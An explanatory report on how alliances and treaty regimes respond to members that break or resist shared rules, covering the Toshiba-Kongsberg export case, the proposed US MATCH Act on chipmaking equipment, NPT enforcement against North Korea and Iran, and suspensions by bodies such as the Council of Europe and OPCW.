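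Accounts of how the sale was discovered differ. Japanese officials said that the trading firm's Moscow manager demanded money for his silence in December 1985 and wrote to COCOM when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had inferred it from a series of clues. A Detroit newspaper made the sale public in late April 1987.

One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would need to spend $25–30 billion to catch up. Other estimates of the damage run from $1 billion to $100 billion, and King's College London says the real figure is hard to determine.

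### How did the three governments respond?

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year from May 1987, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more. Japan then raised the maximum prison term for export violations from three years to five, extended the longest trade ban from one year to three, and planned to increase the number of inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm and charged its manager. Norway also proposed extending the time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten, because some employees could no longer be prosecuted under the two-year limit.

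Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. The Senate voted 78 to 19 against a permanent ban on Toshiba's and Kongsberg's sales. It then backed an amendment by Senator Jake Garn to ban imports from both groups, including their parent companies and subsidiaries, for two to five years.

The Reagan administration opposed the amendment, arguing that other countries might retaliate and that members might be less willing to take part in COCOM. American manufacturers that relied on Toshiba also lobbied against it. Apple, for example, had no other supplier for one of its printers. The final law, the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, limited the import ban to three years and to Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company. The parent companies lost only their US government contracts for that period.

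### Why punish the company and not the government?

Penalizing a company let the allied government side with Washington. Japan's prime minister accused Toshiba Machine of "betraying Japan", which he could hardly have done if the United States had sanctioned Japan itself. Japan also imposed its trade ban before the Senate voted, so it did not need American sanctions to act. The longer prison terms and extra inspectors came later, while Congress was still considering an import ban, and the threat of that ban probably helped bring them about.

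This approach spared the officials who had let the machines through. A MITI memo reportedly advised Toshiba Machine on evading COCOM's rules, and no inspector questioned the company's licence application. The approach also depends on how much the company has to lose. Toshiba sold billions of dollars of goods a year in the United States, while Kongsberg sold almost nothing there, though it hoped to win a missile contract with the US Navy. The broad ban would also have hurt many people uninvolved in the sale, including Toshiba's 4,000 or so American employees.

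Wrubel argued that the United States should add its own sanctions only if Japan's penalties were weaker than American ones for the same offence. Wrubel pointed out that American export law did not cover the sale, because the machines contained no American goods or technology. The United States has since extended its rules to many more foreign-made goods.

### What did the Dutch and Japanese chip controls leave out?

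In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment to China and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. Both did so in 2023. Japan's controls covered 23 types of equipment, and the Dutch controls covered the more advanced of the machines ASML was still selling to China. The Dutch government criticised the American restrictions in 2023 but has tightened its own several times since, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026).

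The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its best machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light, to China. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light, and the better ones shine it through a film of water to print finer lines. Manufacturers can make fairly advanced chips on these immersion machines by printing each layer in several passes. The Dutch rules depend on a machine's precision, so they left out some immersion models, and the government can still license sales of the models they cover.

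The Netherlands and Japan also let their companies maintain equipment in Chinese factories even if they would no longer allow its sale, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. US rules bar the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials from doing the same at the advanced factories those rules cover. The machines China already has need spare parts, software updates and recalibration to keep working, so a ban on new sales alone does little to stop their use.

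### How can American law reach a Dutch machine?

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made product if its maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology. A related rule covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. Under either rule, a Dutch company may need an American licence to ship a machine from the Netherlands to China. The United States cannot stop the shipment at a Dutch port, but it can fine the company or cut off its supply of American parts. ASML is exposed to this because many of its machines use light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in California.

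Existing American rules exempt equipment from some allied countries. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would let officials remove those exemptions. It would also extend American jurisdiction to any foreign product that contains controlled American content, or a chip that was presumably designed or made using American technology. Almost every modern chipmaking machine contains such a chip, so a manufacturer could not avoid the rules by replacing a few American parts.

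### What would the MATCH Act do?

Members of both parties introduced the bill in April 2026. Its main steps, as set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), are:

1. US agencies list the equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. They also list the factories in those countries that make advanced chips.
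2. American diplomats ask allied suppliers to stop selling the listed equipment anywhere in those countries, and to stop supplying or servicing the listed factories.
3. At the deadline, the agencies either certify that every allied supplier has done so or name those that have not. They must then impose American controls on equipment from the named countries, using the foreign direct product rule, limits on American parts, or both.
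4. The agencies may lift these controls if the ally adopts equivalent ones, and must restore them within 60 days of finding that it has materially weakened them.

The whole act would expire after five years. Representative Michael Baumgartner, its lead sponsor in the House, offered a softer version in committee that month, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

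| Provision | Bill as introduced | Substitute offered in committee |
|---|---|---|
| Time to list equipment and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Allies' deadline | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences to supply listed factories | Denied | Normally denied |
| Servicing at listed factories | Denied | Requires a licence |

An amendment also dropped the ban on selling certain etching tools anywhere in China. That left immersion lithography machines as the only equipment under a countrywide ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. By early December, the text under negotiation reportedly combined the original 150 days with the softer rule on servicing (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

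The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, but neither chamber has voted on it as a standalone bill. Supporters have instead tried to attach it, along with two bills on the chips themselves, to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

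On 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the bill was too broad and might be delayed until the following year. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington that week to argue against it.

### Do partial controls let China buy around them?

The sponsors of a bipartisan US bill on chipmaking equipment say that China is buying from the allies what it cannot buy from American companies. Chris McGuire, who supports the bill, says in a statement published by Rep. Goodlander's office, *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, that China has exploited differences between the controls to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of tools. He adds that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China and the second-largest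 Japanese one. It is also the third-largest American one, so the American controls have gaps too.

The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, replied that European controls are effective and that there is "no leakage", according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays Politico. He was denying that equipment slips past European controls, which is compatible with the sponsors' objection to sales that those controls allow.

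American toolmakers have lost Chinese business that their Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists this disadvantage among the sponsors' concerns. The Dutch toolmaker ASML gets about a fifth of its revenue from China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament on 26 November that the bill goes "way too far" and that the Netherlands must set its own export policy. He said that if it passes, he will ask the US administration not to enforce it. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers four days later. Germany has its own interest, since two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", but offered closer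 coordination. The EU was also considering retaliation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026).

### When does pressure on an ally work?

Pressure worked in the Toshiba case partly because nobody defended the sale. Japan and Norway had already accepted the rule, and the companies lied to evade it. But the Dutch government, which shares the aim of keeping the most advanced equipment from China, disagrees about where the limit should be. COCOM's members had the same kind of dispute for decades. In the late 1980s the American control list had 214 categories, of which only 124 matched COCOM's. Western Europe and Japan, which traded more with the Soviet bloc, resisted the wider list.

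The two threats also work differently. Toshiba's penalty was the loss of a separate market, which a company could avoid by obeying the rules. Under the MATCH Act, if the Dutch government refuses to restrict ASML's sales, the United States restricts them itself. ASML loses much the same business either way, so the Dutch government has little financial reason to act first. If it waits, it can blame Washington, lobby for exemptions and hope that the administration does not enforce the law. Acting first would let it keep control over its own licensing, though, which may matter to a government that objects mainly on grounds of sovereignty.

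The bill could therefore close the gap without persuading anyone, if American law does bind ASML. The harm would come where the United States needs willing help. The EU's common list of chip controls depended on all 27 governments accepting commitments that Wassenaar had not adopted, and a resentful Dutch government could decline the next set. It could also share less about refused licences or put less effort into catching smugglers. Private pressure since 2023 has produced several rounds of Dutch controls, but a public deadline makes it harder for ministers to give way, especially when their own parliament is urging them to resist.

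Pressure can also speed up the replacement of the controlled technology. ASML argues that a blockade would make China develop its own equipment faster, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. The company has an interest in saying so, and China was already building up its own toolmakers before the bill. But the effect matters even if it is modest. Suppose, for illustration, that current controls deny China 40% of the chips it could otherwise make with foreign machines, and that Chinese toolmakers need ten years to replace those machines. The controls would deny China four years' worth of output. A complete ban would deny more only if replacement still took more than four years.

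If the present controls already denied 80%, a complete ban would have to hold for more than eight years to be worthwhile. The smaller the remaining gap, the less there is to gain from forcing an ally to close it. The case for a complete ban is stronger if the next few years matter most, as the sponsors believe they do for AI, because the ban has its full effect at the start.

This choice is sharpest for servicing. Under a ban, China's existing machines would soon start to degrade, but Chinese factories would also have an urgent reason to learn to maintain them without ASML. Requiring a licence keeps the factories dependent on foreign engineers and lets governments withdraw that help later.

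## How has the nuclear non-proliferation system treated states that cheat, leave or block?

COCOM had no way to punish a member that broke its rules, and Wassenaar has none. The nuclear non-proliferation system has a procedure that runs from inspectors to the UN Security Council. A majority can carry a case through most of it, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action at the last step.

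### From inspection to sanctions

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return the treaty offers them civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits the parties to negotiate towards disarmament.

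Enforcement has four steps:

1. Each non-nuclear party declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check that none has gone missing.
2. If the inspectors find a breach, the agency's head reports it to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 states. The board can find the state in non-compliance by a simple majority.
3. The board reports the state to the Security Council.
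4. The Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member. This takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The five permanent members are also the five nuclear-weapon states.

A few allies of an accused state cannot block a finding of non-compliance by the IAEA's board the way Poland and Slovakia could block the EU's case against Hungary. In 2005 the board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. Under consensus minus one, where only the accused state's objection is ignored, Venezuela's vote against would have prevented the finding.

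### North Korea: breach and withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to inspect two waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it states what "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea cited American military exercises with South Korea and accused the International Atomic Energy Agency of bias. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only asked it to reconsider its withdrawal.

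In June 1993, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

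The treaty does not mention pausing a withdrawal notice, so other governments could argue that North Korea had to give a fresh three months' notice. That period would have ended in April 2003 anyway. The parties have never agreed on the harder question of whether a state already in breach can escape its duties by leaving. Conference chairs avoided a ruling by having officials keep North Korea's nameplate. The 191 parties counted in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) still include North Korea.

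The Security Council could impose sanctions whatever the answer, because its orders bind North Korea as a UN member, but it imposed none until North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), the first report by the group of states that now monitors the sanctions, counts ten sanctions resolutions between then and December 2017. Russia and China voted for all ten but vetoed the next one in 2022.

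Sanctions made North Korea's weapons programme harder to supply but did not stop it. In early 2024, UN experts found that the country still relied on illicit imports for some missile materials (Davenport, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, 2024). In April 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi put its arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads (Security Council Report, *DPRK (North Korea)*, 2026).

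### Iran: a penalty that no veto could stop

Iran has been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. In 2003 inspectors established that it had hidden nuclear work for 18 years, including uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found in 2005 that Iran had violated its inspection agreement, and the Security Council then imposed several rounds of sanctions. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in a 2015 deal with the Council's five permanent members and Germany, and the Council lifted the sanctions.

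Western governments expected Russia or China to veto any return of the sanctions if Iran broke the deal. The Council's resolution therefore included a procedure known as snapback. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach, and the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a new resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member, which could normally use its veto to protect an accused state, could now use it to block that new resolution and let the sanctions return.

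The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later, and from 2021 it enriched some uranium to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons. The United States tried to restore UN sanctions in 2020 through the deal's snapback procedure, but most Security Council members said it had lost that right by leaving. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to three.

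Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay each won only four votes. The sanctions returned on 28 September, three weeks before the right to restore them expired.

Iran, Russia and China say the return of UN sanctions on Iran is void because the Western side broke the nuclear deal first. The American withdrawal partly supports their argument, but the three European governments had stayed in the deal, and the resolution allowed any participant to trigger the return alone.

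A state that rejects the sanctions is unlikely to enforce them, and snapback did not provide anyone to monitor compliance. According to an October 2026 summary by Newsroom America, Britain's ambassador told the UN General Assembly that vetoes ended the panel of experts on Iran, although the sanctions remain binding.

The EU made a similar reversal with its freeze on Russian assets, but by outvoting Hungary and Slovakia. Russia and China agreed to snapback in 2015, when they wanted the deal and nobody had yet accused Iran of breaking it. They would hardly have accepted it ten years later.

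### Will inspectors return to Iran?

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's vote, and the United States joined nine days later. The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the first strikes.

Iran's last known stock included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which IAEA head Rafael Grossi has said could be enough for up to ten bombs. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but it has made none since June 2025. It also does not know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the strikes began, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

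In June 2026 the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the US government said Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back, as the South China Morning Post's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026) reported. The 60 days set aside for a final agreement ended on 17 August without one. In October, Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to give inspectors access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

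At the board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Grossi reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening more attacks, but would resume its duties when conditions allowed. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

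Iran also complained that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect its confidential data. Iran has reason to worry that an inspector's report could help an attacker choose targets. But secrecy would also help a government hide material for a bomb, and nobody outside Iran can now rule out that it is doing so.

Iranian politicians are also threatening to leave the treaty. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the decision would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities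 Resume* (2026) reports him saying that renewed attacks could trigger withdrawal. On 23 November the foreign ministry said that Iran was still a party and had not decided to leave, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026).

Iran's inspection agreement lasts only while Iran is a party to the NPT. If Iran withdrew, then after the three months' notice the IAEA would lose its legal claim to most of the access it now demands. The matter would then rest with the Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes.

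### India: trade without membership

India is a holdout that never signed the NPT, so it had no obligations under the treaty to break. Its governments have always called the treaty discriminatory because it lets only the five states that tested nuclear weapons early enough keep them. China, one of the five, is India's neighbour and fought a war with it in 1962.

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier states responded by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 the group's rules required every buyer except the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to have all its nuclear facilities under inspection, which shut India out of most of the market.

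In 2005 the United States offered to reopen civilian nuclear trade with India, which it saw as a partner and a counterweight to China. India promised to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, continue the pause in testing it had announced in 1998, and follow the export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. All 45 of the group's members at the time had to agree. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter conditions, including an automatic end to trade if India tested again. They gave way on 6 September 2008 under heavy American pressure, after India publicly reaffirmed the testing pause.

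India's waiver opened more reactors to inspectors. But eight stayed closed to them, and imported fuel for the others left India free to use more of its own uranium for weapons. The waiver also gave an outsider a benefit that the system had reserved for states that renounced nuclear weapons. Under Barrett's model, this weakens the reason to join or stay. However, the waiver was hard to copy because few states have an American president lobbying for them, and no party left the NPT over it.

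India has sought full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016. China has led the opposition, arguing that members should belong to the NPT or that the group should first agree on common criteria for states outside the treaty. Such criteria might also admit Pakistan, China's ally. India can trade under the group's rules but has no vote on them.

### How did eleven states replace a UN panel?

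The Security Council created a panel of eight experts in 2009 to investigate breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. The panel published 20 reports. Its mandate needed regular renewal, and Russia vetoed an extension on 28 March 2024. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained.

Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said that the panel had come to serve Western approaches and spread "biased information". The United States and four allies replied that Russia wanted to hide its own breaches, because the panel had begun to investigate its purchases of North Korean arms for the war in Ukraine. The timing supports their explanation, but Russia had already tried to narrow the panel's work a year earlier.

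Russia could end the panel with a single veto, but it could not end the sanctions, which have no expiry date. Davenport reports that Russia proposed extending the panel if the sanctions also came up for renewal every year. That would have let Russia veto the sanctions too, and the United States refused.

In October 2024 eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work outside the UN. They are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. They pool their governments' information, add material from public sources and publish the results. The team had issued three reports by September 2026:

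- **May 2025, arms.** North Korea sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles and up to 9 million rounds of ammunition in 2024, and more than 11,000 troops late that year.
- **October 2025, cyber activity.** It covers hacking and North Korea's use of IT workers to evade sanctions.
- **September 2026, workers abroad.** North Korea earned up to $800 million from them in 2025, according to Newsroom America's summary of a British government statement.

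The arms report often attributes its findings only to "an MSMT participating state", so readers can't check where the information came from. Some of the findings have outside support. The Open Source Centre, a research group, estimated from public information that Russian ships delivered 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. This is well below the team's figure, though the Centre's estimate counts fewer types of ammunition. Conflict Armament Research, which examines weapons recovered from battlefields, confirmed that missiles found in Ukraine came from North Korea.

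Before publishing its report on North Korean workers abroad, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) notified 35 host countries and included the replies that contained new information, according to *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). Accused governments can therefore respond, but the team decides which replies to print.

The new team, which works outside the UN, has been more candid than the old panel. Russia and China sat on that panel and could keep findings about their own companies out of its published reports. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* predicted that the new team would be more open about breaches by these companies, but warned that members might treat China leniently to protect their trade. The team's report on workers shows little sign of such leniency, as it has separate chapters on China and Russia.

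The team has less standing than the UN panel had with governments that take neither side. Those governments used to receive requests from a UN body. The requests now come from eleven states led by or allied with the United States, and 38 North thought many governments would ignore them. Russian and Chinese panel members had also challenged the evidence, which made any finding they did accept more persuasive. According to Security Council Report, some Council members seem to think the team lacks the authority of a body mandated by the Council. Security Council Report suggests, among other things, adding members and explaining more about how the team works.

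The team's recommendations lead mainly to national penalties, because Russia and China can block new listings in the UN sanctions committee. In October 2026, the eleven states and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activity and workers abroad, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). These sanctions do little to stop trade with Russia and China, North Korea's two largest trading partners.

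North Korea calls the team an American-backed "ghost group" that unlawfully interferes in its economic relations (Hou 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). Its foreign ministry said the team had fabricated the report on workers to make ordinary cooperation look illegal, in breach of the UN Charter (조 2026, *北, ‘노동자 불법파견’ 보고서 반발…“조작·국제사회 우롱*). North Korea's objection to the team's authority has some basis, since the Security Council never created the team. But the Council imposed the sanctions, and any state may publish evidence that another is breaking them.

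### Three review conferences without an agreed text

The parties to the NPT normally meet every five years to review it, and any final document must be adopted by consensus. They failed to agree on one in 2015, 2022 and 2026.

| Year | Who blocked agreement | Disputed text |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The United States | A plan for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction |
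| 2022 | Russia | References to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia occupies |
| 2026 | Nobody formally; the main dispute was between the United States and Iran | A sentence that Iran can never have nuclear weapons |

In 2015 the US government objected to the plan, saying it set an arbitrary deadline. The US also did not want a conference imposed on Israel, which is not a party to the NPT. Britain and Canada supported the objection. Russia's delegation called the 2022 text unbalanced and political.

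In 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft forward for adoption because he saw no consensus. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on the sentence about Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites had been removed. The American delegate said that Iran had held the other parties "hostage". Viet's decision kept him neutral, but it also meant that no government had to block the text in public.

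The United States then proposed adopting only the paragraphs on improving future reviews. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. China objected to adopting one part of a package separately.

Negotiators had already cut the text from 13 pages to eight in search of consensus. They dropped its paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, apparently because of Russian objections. The five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, blames them for the lack of any deadline for action.

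The failure left the parties without a common statement or new commitments. They also lost a plan for the nuclear-weapon states to answer questions in person about their national reports. The treaty does not depend on these conferences, because the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. Inspections, the IAEA board's powers and the ban on acquiring weapons continue. The treaty also survived the parties' failures to agree on a final document in 1980, 1990 and 2005, but they had never before failed three times in a row. The next conference is in 2031.

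### Has the NPT worked?

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 states might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Today nine have them: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Of the 186 parties that promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, only North Korea has acquired them.

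These numbers make the treaty look more effective than it was. India, Pakistan and Israel wanted the bomb and never joined, while most of the states that did join had no programme to give up. By Downs and colleagues' test of depth, such a record is weak evidence that the treaty changed what states did. Some members, such as Sweden and Switzerland, did give up something real, since they had studied building a bomb before they signed. American pressure and protection also kept South Korea and Taiwan from building one, so the treaty was not the only cause of restraint.

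The cases in which the IAEA board found a breach are a harder test.

| State | Year of first finding | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Inspectors dismantled its programme after it lost the Gulf War |
| Romania | 1992 | A new government had itself reported its predecessor's breach |
| North Korea | 1993 | It left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Libya | 2004 | It had already agreed with the United States and Britain to disarm |
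| Iran | 2005 | Sanctions, a deal, then sanctions and air strikes |
| Syria | 2011 | Israel had bombed its reactor in 2007; the Security Council did not act |

Only one of the six states has nuclear weapons, but force was much of the reason. Iraq's programme ended because of the war over Kuwait, and inspectors had missed much of the programme beforehand. Libya gave up its programme after years of sanctions and months after the American invasion of Iraq, though it had been seeking better relations with the West since before the invasion. Romania is the only one of the six that corrected its breach without outside pressure.

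Force also damages the inspections on which the treaty relies. The strikes of 2025 wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants, but the agency then lost track of the uranium. The strikes may also change how other governments weigh the risks of building a bomb or going without one. North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb, and nobody has attacked it. Libya gave up its programme, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader. Iran had no bomb and was still a party to the treaty when two nuclear-armed states attacked it.

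## When can a member be suspended or expelled, and does it work?

Suspension temporarily takes away some of a member's rights, usually its vote or its seat, while expulsion ends its membership. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause for either. Only about 37% of international organisations have a suspension rule in their charters, according to *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024). A written rule settles in advance who decides and whether the accused state can block the decision.

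| Rule | Who starts it | Who must agree | Accused state's vote | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 5 | Security Council, after taking enforcement action against the state | Two-thirds of votes in the General Assembly | Counts, and a permanent member can veto | Rights of membership |
| UN Charter, Article 6 | Security Council | Two-thirds of votes in the General Assembly | Counts, and a permanent member can veto | Membership |
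| Council of Europe, Article 8 | Committee of Ministers | Two-thirds of votes cast, and a majority of all members | The state has no right to a hearing | Its seat, then membership |
| OSCE, Prague Document | Any member | All other members | Does not count | Its seat, in the one case so far |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII | Executive Council | Two-thirds of votes cast | Counts | Vote and offices, but never membership |
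| Mercosur, Ushuaia Protocol | The other members, after talks with the state | All other members | Does not count | Its seat, up to its trade rights |
| Vienna Convention, Article 60 | Any other party | All other parties | Does not count | Some or all of the treaty's benefits |

If all the other members must agree, one ally can protect the accused state, as Poland and Slovakia protected Hungary from Article 7 of the EU treaty. A two-thirds rule lets the majority overrule a small group of allies, even if the accused state votes too.

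The UN has never used Article 5 or Article 6. In October 1974 the United States, Britain and France vetoed a proposal to expel South Africa over apartheid. The General Assembly then rejected the credentials of South Africa's delegates, a step that did not need the Security Council's approval, and kept them out of its meetings until 1994.

### Why did Russia lose one seat and keep another?

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, removed Russia within three weeks of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Its Committee of Ministers, where each government has a vote, suspended Russia's right of representation on 25 February. On 15 March Russia gave notice of its withdrawal, which would have taken effect at the end of the year, but the Committee ended its membership the next day.

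This was the first use of Article 8. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Question of Expelling Recalcitrant Member States* (2022), the lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras objects that Russia had no chance to answer the charges and no court to appeal to. He also doubts that the Committee followed its own rule, because it never asked Russia to withdraw before ending its membership. A hearing would have changed little, since nobody disputed that Russian troops were in Ukraine, but it would matter in a case where the facts were in doubt.

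The Council had tried a milder penalty in 2014, when its Parliamentary Assembly took away the Russian delegation's voting rights because Russia had annexed Crimea. Russia's members of parliament then stayed away from the Assembly, and in 2017 the government stopped paying its contribution to the Council's budget (Steininger, 2021). The Assembly restored the delegation's rights in 2019, although Russia still held Crimea.

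Expulsion also removed a check on the Russian government. Russians had brought more cases to the European Court of Human Rights than any other nationality, and they can no longer sue there over anything that happened after 16 September 2022.

Russia kept its seat in the OSCE, which would have needed the agreement of all 56 other members to suspend it, including Belarus, which had let Russia invade Ukraine from its territory. Russia then used its vote to end the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine, whose mandate ran out on 31 March 2022. Grundsfeld's *In the Eye of the Beholder* uses Russia's case to show how overlapping organisations treat the same state differently, and finds that the state's relationship with each organisation explains this better than the wording of suspension clauses does.

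The members also lost a mission when they did suspend a state. In 1992 they excluded Yugoslavia's government from their meetings, and soon afterwards they sent monitors to Kosovo and two other regions of the country. In mid-1993 Yugoslavia refused to extend the monitors' stay unless it got its seat back, and they had to leave. War broke out in Kosovo less than five years later. Suspending Russia would have removed the veto that closed the mission in Ukraine, where the host government wanted the monitors. In Yugoslavia the accused state was also the host, so suspending it gave it a reason to end the mission.

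### Syria lost its vote but kept its duties

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Syria joined in 2013. Its investigators later found that Bashar al-Assad's government had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in 2017. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not, and in April 2021 France proposed a suspension on behalf of 46 countries. Oman Observer reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against, including Syria's, and 34 abstentions.

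The 87 votes in favor were 85% of those cast for or against but only 64% of the 136 states counted, so the motion would have failed if abstentions had counted as opposition. Many governments that would not publicly support a suspension were still willing to let it happen.

Syria lost its votes in the OPCW's Conference and Executive Council, and the right to stand for the Council or hold office, according to Security Council Report's *OPCW C-25/DEC.9*. CCTV+'s *Netherlands-Syria/Chemical Weapons* (2021) reported that China objected to deciding the matter by vote, and that Russia and Syria said the West was politicising the organisation.

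The penalty didn't change Assad's conduct. In November 2023 the member states found that Syria still had undeclared weapons, and agreed on measures to restrict transfers of chemicals to it (OPCW, 2023). Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government began to cooperate. On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal that 67 states sponsored, according to DW.

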